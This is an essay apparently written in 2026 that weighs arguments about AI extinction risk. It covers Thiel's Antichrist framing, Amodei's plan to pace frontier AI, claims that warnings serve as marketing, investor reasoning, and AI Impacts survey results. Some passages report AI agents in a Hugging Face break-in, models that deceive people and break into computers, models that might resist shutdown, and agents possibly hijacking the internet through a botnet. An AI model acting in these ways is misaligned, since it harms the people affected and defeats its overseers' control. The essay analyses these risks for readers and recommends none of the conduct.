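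Amodei responds to Khosla's problem by proposing to slow down and hold China back at the same time. His September essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry attacked the essay. Keeping chips from China might give American companies enough of a lead to spend more time on testing, but a government that sees the policy as an attack has little reason to join a common slowdown. Earlier chip controls may also have helped China in the long run, since Gordon reports that they pushed companies such as Huawei to make their own chips.

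### Thiel on Antichrist and Armageddon

Thiel takes the possibility of catastrophe more seriously than Khosla did in 2023. He set out his view in October 2024, when Peter Robinson interviewed him for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Much of his argument is in religious language.

Armageddon, in the Book of Revelation, is where armies gather for the final battle. Thiel uses the word for any way people might destroy the world, whether by nuclear war, an engineered disease or AI. The Antichrist, in Christian tradition, is a deceiver who puts himself in Christ's place and wins the world's allegiance before the end. Thiel told Robinson that the Antichrist could be a person, a type of person or a whole system. He sees Nero and Napoleon as early examples and thinks communism might be another. They share the ambition to rule a single world state.

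Thiel starts from two early 1900s stories, one by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the other by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic leader takes over the world, but neither story convincingly explains how. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied the missing explanation, because once people knew they could destroy the world, a ruler could offer to save them from it. A 1946 film presented the choice as "one world or none". *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Robinson brought up, says that humanity may need effective global governance to contain dangerous technologies. Thiel thinks that for AI this would mean the world government that logs every keystroke.

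He objects to such a government because nothing would remain outside it. Nobody could leave for a freer country, no rival power could resist it, and no other society could show that its policies were wrong. It would be like "East Germany with no escape". He also doubts that it would work. In his telling, the Antichrist comes first and Armageddon follows anyway, perhaps because "somehow the AI still goes mad".

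None of this depends on Christianity. Rulers have often used emergencies to take powers that they later kept. The greater the threat, the more power people are willing to hand over, so a threat to all human life could justify almost anything. Thiel prefers the biblical wording because "one world or none" makes a world state sound like the only sane choice, whereas "Antichrist or Armageddon" presents two disasters and encourages people to look for a third way.

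Thiel goes further and says that people should be "way more worried" about the Antichrist, because nobody else is. People can talk about Armageddon in public without embarrassment, while anyone who mentions the Antichrist sounds mad. That neglect is a reason for a few people to study the danger, but it does not show how large the danger is, since people may neglect something because it is unlikely. In 2026 the governments that would have to create a world authority showed little sign of wanting one. Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", the Indian Express reported, and Beijing had attacked Amodei's far more modest plan. Thiel could reply that a bad enough scare would change their minds. The chief executives' calls for a slowdown after the Hugging Face incident give him some support, though none of them asked for a world government.

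Slowing AI might even make the state Thiel fears less likely. A government that recorded everyone's keystrokes would need AI to read them all. Thiel has said that computers could give China "more powerful Leninist controls", including software that recognises people's faces wherever they go, though he thinks others exaggerate the effect. He co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis to governments. As with Khosla, the danger he ranks above AI is partly something people would do with AI. But plenty of surveillance technology already exists, and a slowdown that let governments keep using it wouldn't protect anyone from it.

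### Stagnation

Thiel also fears that progress will stop. He told Robinson that new technologies are dangerous, but that in some sense it is "even more dangerous not to do them". Without economic growth, people can get richer only by taking from others, so he expects them to become nastier and their politics more autocratic. He therefore thinks stagnation would lead to the same kind of tyranny as fear would.

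He has argued for years that progress has slowed almost everywhere outside computing. His examples include passenger travel, which became slower when Concorde stopped flying in 2003. He sees AI as the main exception, and told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that without it "there's just nothing going on". But he also said that AI was probably about as important as the internet in the late 1990s, and that he wasn't sure it would be enough to end the stagnation.

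If AI is a technology on the scale of the internet, as Thiel estimates, it is unlikely to kill everyone, but the world could also survive getting it a few years late. If it turns out to be far more powerful than he expects, a delay would do more harm, and so might an accident. The harm from delay therefore rises and falls with the danger of AI, and Thiel's argument holds only if the harm from delay is greater.

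The alternative Thiel describes is also more extreme than most proposals. He was arguing against a complete halt to growth, which he associates with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, a group concerned with the world's long-term problems. Slowing the development of the most advanced AI models would leave the rest of the economy free to grow, and companies could keep finding uses for existing models. Amodei has said that pacing AI does not mean stopping it. Growth also does not guarantee freedom, as China's decades of rapid growth under one-party rule have shown. Thiel would answer that restrictions rarely stay modest, and nuclear power is a good example.

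### From theory to accusation

In the Hoover interview, Thiel presents the Antichrist mostly as a way of thinking about a hard choice, but in later work he applies the idea to particular people. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco, and leaked recordings made them national news. He repeated the series in Rome the following March. He and Wolfe have also written two essays for *First Things*, a conservative American religious journal, and Lichtenberg described the second in July 2026.

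Thiel argues that people in earlier centuries might have pictured the Antichrist as a mad scientist rather than an administrator. Lichtenberg reports that Thiel calls climate activists and AI safety researchers the Antichrist's "legionnaires", meaning foot soldiers who don't know who they serve. Thiel's examples are the campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the risk from AI. In his view they mean well, but the treaties and bans they call for would give a future tyrant the institutions he needs.

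This is reasonable as a warning about unintended consequences, but Lichtenberg objects that the religious frame closes the debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a regulation in good faith with the forces of the Antichrist. Andreessen asked people who fear AI what would prove them wrong. The same question applies to Thiel's theory, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. Solovyov's Antichrist is a charming humanitarian, so a proposal that looks kind and sensible fits the description at least as well as one that looks sinister.

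Thiel takes "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, as the Antichrist's slogan, but the letter doesn't clearly support his argument either. In it, people are saying that they have peace and safety when destruction suddenly comes upon them. This reads as a warning against complacency, which would apply more naturally to those who say that the danger of AI is small.

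### Limits without a world government

Countries have restricted dangerous technology before without giving up their independence to a world government. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most of the world's states have promised not to build them, and international inspectors visit their nuclear sites. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit their arsenals, although each thought the other wanted to dominate the world.

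Khosla thinks treaties on AI would be pointless. He writes in his essay that nobody can verify how a country uses AI, whereas the use of a nuclear or biological weapon is obvious. But nuclear inspectors check the places where a country could make the material for a bomb, so they don't rely on seeing one used. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the chips and the very large data centres that companies use to train the most advanced models, and a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. The history of biological weapons does support his doubts about treaties, though not for the reason he gives, because the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then ran a huge secret programme.

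Counting chips also has limits. Gordon notes that Chinese developers often get strong results from modest hardware. If that continues, inspectors will have to watch smaller and smaller sites, which could eventually lead to the sort of surveillance that Thiel describes. A few violations may also matter more than they have with nuclear weapons. The world has so far survived North Korea leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building a bomb, but one violator would be enough to end human control if a single uncontrolled AI system could do so.

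Thiel told Douthat that no world government regulates nuclear reactors, but other countries defer to the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so an inventor it turns down can't build a new kind of reactor in Argentina instead. He thinks drug regulation works similarly. This is a fair point against the view that only a formal world state could hold back a technology everywhere. It also weakens his own argument, because this caution led to fewer reactors, and the countries that deferred to the American regulator did not lose their freedom.

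His argument is strongest against the strictest proposals. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the Indian Express that the world needed an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on developing more powerful AI. Enforcing one for decades, against countries and companies that wanted to cheat, might well require intrusive powers. The argument is much weaker against placing independent inspectors inside AI companies, the first step in Amodei's plan.

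Thiel doesn't reject every international agreement. He told Robinson that countries should perhaps have trade treaties but should send negotiators who don't believe in free trade, because they would read the details and hold out for better terms. The same approach could work for AI if the negotiators feared a global authority as much as the technology.

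## The claims that warnings sell AI and that investors cannot act on them

Unlike Khosla and Thiel, who worry about where a slowdown might lead, Burry objects to it because of who is asking for it. He and Andrew Ng think AI companies talk about danger because it makes them money. Many professional investors don't dispute the danger but find it no help in deciding what to buy.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

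Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models have become better at helping to build the next ones. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and he fears it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face attack. It did little damage, but he thinks that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that in six to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

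He proposes three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its rivals.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
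3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they are keeping to it.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He writes that studying the models of that period for signs of dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can examine those faults directly. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more careful operations, longer testing and research into what happens inside the models. He wants companies to begin voluntarily because laws take time to pass.

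### The case that fear is good for business

Burry replied within two days. He wrote that the talk of danger would protect the companies already ahead and supply the hype they needed to sell shares to the public. According to Vanguardia's *Crisis de gigantes en IA es ‘pura exageración y palabrería’: Michael Burry* (2026), he also suspected that a voluntary slowdown would give AI companies an excuse for slower growth that they can't control. Tom's Guide reported that he expected a slowdown to hold back Chinese and open-source competitors.

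In October he added that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to join the oligopoly of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. He doubted they would succeed and expected much of the data-centre spending to be wasted, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *'Big Short' Michael Burry Says OpenAI, Anthropic Want To Join Big Tech's*. He was betting against Nvidia and several other AI shares at the time.

Ng made a similar argument in New Delhi that month, citing three motives, according to NDTV Profit. The first is publicity, because people talk about a company that says its product could end the world. The second is fundraising, because the same statement persuades investors that the technology must be powerful. The third is regulatory capture, which is Andreessen's Bootlegger argument applied to free models. A company that has spent billions of dollars training a model doesn't want another group to give one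 away, and frightened regulators might prevent that.

Some facts fit this claim. Anthropic confidentially filed draft papers for a share sale on 1 June, three months before Amodei's essay. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, warned against letting large AI companies coordinate in ways that keep out cheaper rivals. The Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

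But Burry's objection doesn't apply equally to every part of the plan. Letting evaluators into Anthropic doesn't hold back a Chinese competitor. Limits on the pace of progress could protect OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if the limits also apply to the companies behind them, which would otherwise catch up. The commercial advantage therefore depends on getting all American companies to agree and on keeping advanced chips away from China, and Amodei asks for both. He also has a safety reason for this, since a slowdown achieves little if a less careful company takes the lead.

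OpenAI's plans for a share sale are harder to explain with the theory that warnings sell AI. Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because the focus on safety made it an "ill-advised moment". If fear attracts investors, it should have been a good moment to sell shares. Burry thinks the delay also helps the sales pitch, because it makes the technology look so powerful that it needs extraordinary precautions. That is possible, but if both selling shares and delaying the sale count as evidence of hype, OpenAI's choice is a weak test of the theory.

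### How old the warnings are

Some of the warnings are older than the companies. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI launched, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his work on AI risk to 2016. That year, while at Google, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper about how AI systems might do harm by accident. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

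Both men also softened their tone as their companies grew. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think humanity would go extinct and that the future was going to be great. His September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age", doesn't mention extinction. The following month Amodei published a long essay on how well things could go, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". If their warnings had been mainly a way of raising money, we wouldn't expect them to play down the danger in these years, when both companies were raising large sums.

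The early warnings could still have been partly self-interested. OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised to develop AI safely, and such a promise attracts donors and staff only if they think AI might be dangerous. Altman and Amodei may also have sincerely believed their warnings and later found them useful. They warned of the danger too early to have invented it for the share sales of 2026, but that doesn't explain why both men returned to it in September. Either the Hugging Face attack or Anthropic's approaching share sale would explain the timing.

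### Technology companies without a safety brand

If talk of extinction sold AI, the heads of the other big technology companies should have taken it up too. Most have done the opposite:

- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid, and in September 2026 he opposed a coordinated slowdown.
- Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018.
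- Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving.
- Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models. He compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023, and on the day that Ng spoke in New Delhi he called the warnings "cheap" and "made up".

There are exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, backed Amodei.

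This counts against the broad claim that fear of AI is good for the whole industry, but it does little to weaken Burry's narrower one. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down, and Meta was trying to catch up, so both had reasons to oppose a slowdown that the two leaders might welcome. Self-interest could explain what each side said, so it is a poor way to decide who is right.

### How Anthropic described the danger to buyers of its shares

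Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give to people who might buy its shares, on 26 October. In it, the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down. Nearly a third of the 335 pages dealt with risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, an expert on share sales, told CBS that such long lists of risks are common. Companies have good reason to write them, because shareholders can sue if a company hides a danger. The warning is therefore weak evidence of either salesmanship or sincerity.

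The filing's emphasis is more informative. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot", because the company wants to sound as normal as possible. Mowshowitz is more worried about AI than Amodei is, so he was likely to think any treatment too mild. Still, the filing is written for investors, whom Burry and Ng expect a company to impress with talk of doom, and Anthropic seems to have preferred to reassure them.

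Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's core business plan relies on recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. In September, Amodei had written that this process must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz concluded that, apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Critics can fairly say that the company is building what its chief executive warns about, but while this is a reason to doubt its restraint, it doesn't reduce the danger.

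### What a motive can show

A warning from someone who profits by it deserves less weight, but that doesn't make it false. Suppose a woman puts the chance that AI is seriously dangerous at 5%, and then reads a company's warning. If the company would have issued it whether or not the danger was real, she should stay at 5%. If she thinks the company was 80% likely to issue it if the danger is real and 60% likely if it isn't, she should move up to about 6.6%. To go below 5%, she would have to believe that companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger. Burry and Ng give her a reason to ignore the warning, but not a reason to become less worried than she was before reading it.

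She can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on what the company says about itself. METR's researchers read what the agents wrote during the Hugging Face attack, and Hugging Face knew independently that someone had broken in. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has no AI model to sell. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) quotes him telling the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, but that nobody really knows how to estimate it.

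### Why the danger stays out of share prices

In September, just before Amodei's essay, Anthropic employees were publicly warning that AI could kill everyone. Peck asked people in finance whether this worried them. Naveen Sarma of S&P said the end of civilisation doesn't usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said investors were looking at how fast the companies' revenue had grown.

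Some thought the warnings might even help AI companies, because if models are dangerously powerful, companies and governments that could once do without AI will need it to defend themselves. Singh said a company wants this attention when it is presenting itself to buyers before a share sale. This supports Burry's and Ng's view that fear can sell. But customers buy defensive software to protect against misuse, mainly cyberattacks, since they can't buy protection against extinction.

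Others saw financial risks in the warnings. The investor Paul Kedrosky said opinions were "all over the map", and that some people feared the White House would take a stake in an AI company and dilute the other shareholders. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, worried less about the end of humanity than about an ordinary failure. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

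### Two portfolios and a 10% chance of extinction

Investors can ignore the risk of extinction even if they don't think it is small. Suppose an investor has $100 to put into AI shares or government bonds, and believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone before the investment pays out. If people survive, AI is equally likely to succeed or disappoint.

| Outcome | Chance | AI shares | Bonds |
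|---|---|---|---|
| People survive and AI succeeds | 45% | $200 | $105 |
| People survive and AI disappoints | 45% | $60 | $105 |
| Extinction | 10% | $0 | $0 |
| Average | | $117 | $94.50 |

The shares do better on average. With no chance of extinction, the shares would average $130 and the bonds $105, and with a 90% chance they would average $13 and $10.50. The shares average about 24% more in each case, because the risk of extinction reduces both averages in the same proportion. A cautious investor might still prefer the bonds, but she would then prefer them at any extinction risk short of certainty. Someone who owns AI shares could therefore believe either that AI is harmless or that it will probably kill her.

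The example holds only if extinction risk doesn't affect what the investments are worth when people survive. In practice it might, because fear could increase demand for AI, as some of Peck's interviewees expect, or lead governments to restrict it. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also leave most investors alive, and they would care a great deal about the value of their savings.

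The claim that investors can't act on warnings also assumes that they can't change the risk. Someone with a few shares can barely change it, and buyers of Anthropic's shares will have little say because the founders keep control through a special class of share, according to Mowshowitz. But a venture capitalist who decides which companies get money can affect the risk, and so can Andreessen, who pays for election campaigns about AI law, although their portfolios give them no reason to.

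### What interest rates should show

The investor in the example must choose between two assets, but she could also spend the money. People have less reason to save if they expect the world to end soon, or if they expect to be much richer soon, because a little extra money will matter less to them once they are rich. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish use this idea in their paper "Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates" to argue that long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation, should rise if markets expect AI to bring either extinction or very rapid growth. In both cases people would want to save less and borrow more, so borrowers would have to offer lenders a higher rate.

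A simple version of the theory shows how large the effect might be. Let r be the real interest rate, g the growth in a saver's spending over the next year, and p the chance that she won't survive it. Let i stand for ordinary impatience, the extra she wants simply for waiting. Assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she spends twice as much. She is then equally willing to spend a little more now or to lend it for a year when

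1 + r = (1 + i) × (1 + g) ÷ (1 − p)

The real interest rate is roughly the sum of impatience, expected growth and the yearly risk of extinction, when all of these are small. With impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is about 3%. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade is about 1% a year, which raises the rate to about 4%. If AI were expected to increase growth to 30% a year with no risk of extinction, the rate would be about 31%.

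The paper also compares countries, and finds that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. An early version, published in January 2023, concluded from the low rates of the time that markets did not expect AI to bring either outcome within 30 years. If that reasoning is sound, low rates count against both optimists such as Khosla and people who expect AI to kill everyone.

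Real interest rates are a much better test of whether investors expect explosive growth than of whether they expect extinction. A jump to 31% would be impossible to miss, but the one-point rise from a 10% chance of extinction could easily be lost among other changes. Between the end of 2021 and October 2023, the real yield on ten-year American government bonds rose by more than three points while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. Investors could have come to believe in that chance of extinction during this period, and nobody could have told from the bond market. A high rate would also not show whether investors expected disaster or abundance.

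Workers who believed Khosla's forecast of job losses would have good reason to save more. If enough of them did, real interest rates could fall even though they expected AI to transform the economy.

Another objection is that investors may not have thought about the question. Those who have can bet on an AI transformation or extinction by shorting long-term bonds, which pays off if interest rates rise. But they make money only if other investors come to share their view in time, and they collect nothing if extinction comes first. A fund manager who expects the world to end soon can't spend her clients' savings. Ordinary savers can spend their own, but few have a forecast for AI. Low rates are therefore some evidence that investors don't expect a transformation soon, but weak evidence about the danger of AI.

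### What fund managers fear

Bank of America asks fund managers every month to name the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would badly hurt markets. In the September results, published three days after Amodei's essay, a third of managers named an uncontrolled rise in bond yields, according to Investment Week's *Fund managers view spike in bond yields as biggest tail risk* (2026). Managers were also worried about inflation, which pushes up ordinary bond yields too, so their answer is not clear evidence of the effect Chow and his colleagues predict.

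By November, AI topped the list. The bank surveyed 169 managers, who managed $461 billion, between 6 and 12 November, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that 34% named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, up from 23% in October, while the share naming bond yields had dropped to 13%. Another 31% named a debt crisis among hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, according to Teleborsa's *BofA, gestori hanno ridotto l'esposizione al settore tech nella misura più ampia* (2026).

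The managers acted on this fear by cutting their holdings of technology shares by more than in any month since June 2006, CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* reported. The share who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who disagreed by a record 38 percentage points. While 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, only 3% predicted a recession.

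When fund managers name AI as their biggest risk, they mean an AI bubble, so reporting their answer without that detail would be misleading. A bubble bursts when the technology earns less than investors had hoped, which may happen because it is less capable than they thought. The danger that Amodei describes comes from AI that is too capable for people to control. A sudden leap in ability could therefore reassure fund managers while alarming safety researchers. A crash might even reduce that danger for a while by leaving companies with less money for data centres, unless they cut spending on safety work first.

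The survey also does not show that the managers think extinction is unlikely. Bank of America asks them about risks to markets, so even a manager who expected AI to kill everyone would have little reason to mention it.

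## How likely AI researchers think catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has been asking AI researchers about extinction since 2016, a question Bank of America doesn't ask fund managers. It has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

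In January 2024, after the third survey, news outlets ran headlines saying researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was the median answer to a question that covered more than extinction, and the median was 10% when the question was worded differently.

### How the survey works

Grace and her colleagues write individually to everyone they can reach who has recently published in leading AI venues. They drew names from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and added three more conferences and a journal in 2023. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents receive about $50 each. The team first tested the questions on volunteers who thought aloud as they answered, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

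The survey randomly assigns different questions to different respondents, which keeps it short and helps researchers detect framing effects. If two large groups differ only by chance and give clearly different answers to two versions of a question, the wording is probably the cause.

Everyone gets two kinds of question about extinction. For the first, they imagine that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then give the chance that the long-run effect on humanity will be extremely good, good on balance, neutral, bad on balance or extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of "extremely bad". The second kind has three versions, and each person sees one of them:

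- a general version, on the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"
- a loss-of-control version, on the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will have that result
- a version like the general one, but limited to the next 100 years.

All three versions concern existential risk, so a catastrophe that people recovered from would not count.

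### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

The first survey had 352 respondents, the second 738 and the third 2,778. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar, general version | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar, loss-of-control version | not asked | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% |

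AI researchers surveyed in 2016 thought an extremely good outcome from AI was more likely than an extremely bad one. Their median estimates were 20% and 5%, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Half of them thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion", a runaway form of the recursive self-improvement that Amodei now fears, was probably wrong.

The loss-of-control medians are odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be a more likely cause than AI in general. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so the answers are inconsistent between groups, not within any one person's response. Perhaps describing how things might go wrong made the outcome easier to imagine. Since a few extra words doubled the median, the difference between 5% and 10% should not carry much weight.

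Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. The lowest share came from the question with five outcomes. For the three versions that asked about extinction, the shares were between 41% and 51%, according to IFLScience.

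About 68% of these researchers thought that good results from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents were optimists who saw a serious risk. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Many of these researchers would agree with an investor who expects AI to do a great deal of good, but many wouldn't see that expectation as a reason to dismiss the danger.

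### The survey of December 2024

For the fourth survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in the same six venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

The median answer to the general version was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, the 1,489 respondents gave a mean of 18.2%. Of these, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports the same mean and median in round numbers. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, according to quartiles the commentator Richard Hanania cites in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. The highest answers reached 100%.

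These researchers don't represent the whole AI industry. Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues that AI Impacts uses. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they came out. The respondents didn't know about the Hugging Face attack, which might have made some of them more worried, though not those who saw it as Ng did.

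### Whether concern has risen

Comparing mismatched figures can exaggerate or hide the change since 2023. Comparing the lowest share from 2023, 38%, with the 51% of 2024 suggests a large rise in concern. Comparing the 2023 median for loss of control with the 2024 general median suggests no change, because both are 10%.

The fair comparison uses the general version of the question in both years. The median answer rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%, if we take the 2023 figure from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

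The median could double without many people changing their minds, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 46 say 10% or more and 54 say 5% or less. If five of the 54 move up to 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10%. Something like this probably happened between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. On the general version in 2023, between 41% and 50% of respondents must have given at least 10%. In 2024, the share across the three versions was 51%, so the median only just reached 10%.

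The rise in the mean could be partly due to chance. If about 750 people answered the general version in 2024 (half of the total, as in 2023), and a typical answer was 20 to 25 percentage points from the mean, the margin of error on the difference between the two years would be about two points, roughly the size of the rise. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so slightly different groups of people may have answered the two surveys.

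Other answers moved in the same direction. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and those surveyed in 2024 gave the same chance by 2042. The share who would feel most optimistic if AI advanced much more slowly rose from 5% to 9%. Concern has probably risen since 2023, but it has not come close to doubling.

### Who wrote the questions

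AI Impacts has links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI as one of the world's great dangers. Critics say this shapes the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 because of how it framed the subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes the same complaint in its title. Other critics object that asking experts for a probability of extinction implies they have special knowledge of it and makes their answers look like findings.

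Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, and that it would make no sense to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it. This answers a charge of dishonesty, but funders don't need to pressure anyone if they choose researchers who already share their concerns. Such researchers may honestly write questions that critics like Dietterich find slanted.

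The answers are better evidence on whether the survey frightened people into high estimates. If it had, the question with five outcomes, which gives equal room to very good and very bad futures, should have produced a lower median than the general question, which named only a disaster. Both medians were 5% in 2023. Half of the respondents had also answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before anything mentioned extinction.

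Still, both questions mentioned extinction to people who might never have brought it up. In a different survey, which let researchers describe their main worry in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. AI Impacts' answers show how likely researchers think extinction is when asked, but researchers may rarely think about it otherwise.

Grace chose the phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. She accepts that nobody can tell how much of the 5% or 10% is for literal extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. Headlines about a 5% chance of AI killing everyone therefore went beyond what the researchers had said.

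### Who answered

Only one in ten of the people invited to take the survey in 2024 replied. Some medical journals want response rates above 60%. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results will exaggerate concern in the field.

Grace points out that surveys with very long invitation lists usually get response rates of about 10%, and that another large survey of AI researchers got 4%. Her survey's response rate is respectable by comparison, but its sample could still be biased.

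She has several reasons for thinking that the selection effect is small:

1. Most people who received the vague invitation couldn't know that it would lead to questions about extinction.
2. Hardly anyone left on finding out. In 2023, 95% of those who answered one question went on to the end.
3. In 2022, she sent invitations under different names and logos, including that of an institute known for its worries about AI, and the response rate barely changed.
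4. Only 10% of respondents in 2023 said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, so safety specialists can't have made up much of the sample.

For her best check, she looked at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about those effects, meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Worry about AI is unlikely to have led them to take the survey. Their median answer in 2023 was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

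This is strong evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5% figure. The 2024 median of 10% is more sensitive to who took part, since only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If one in ten respondents had taken part out of concern about AI, and all of them had given at least 10%, then without them only about 46% of the remaining respondents would have given 10% or more. The median would fall below 10%, probably to 5%.

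The nine-tenths of invited researchers who gave no answer could affect the result even more. If only 20% of them would have given a probability of 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 23% instead of 51%. Nobody knows the true figure, but it can't be close to zero, because about 760 published researchers gave such an answer.

Survey bias can also make estimates of the risk too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field, since optimism is a reason to join it. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than others to reply to a 2023 survey, but those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

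An event at Harvard in 2026 gives some idea of the effect of strong selection on survey answers. Before a public discussion of the risk from AI, audience members answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their mean answer was about 50%, roughly three times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, but they also differed from the researchers in other ways, and the question was worded slightly differently.

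### Whether the answers are more than guesses

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to work out the odds of AI killing off humanity. There are no past cases to count, and AI researchers are not trained forecasters, as Grace and her colleagues admit.

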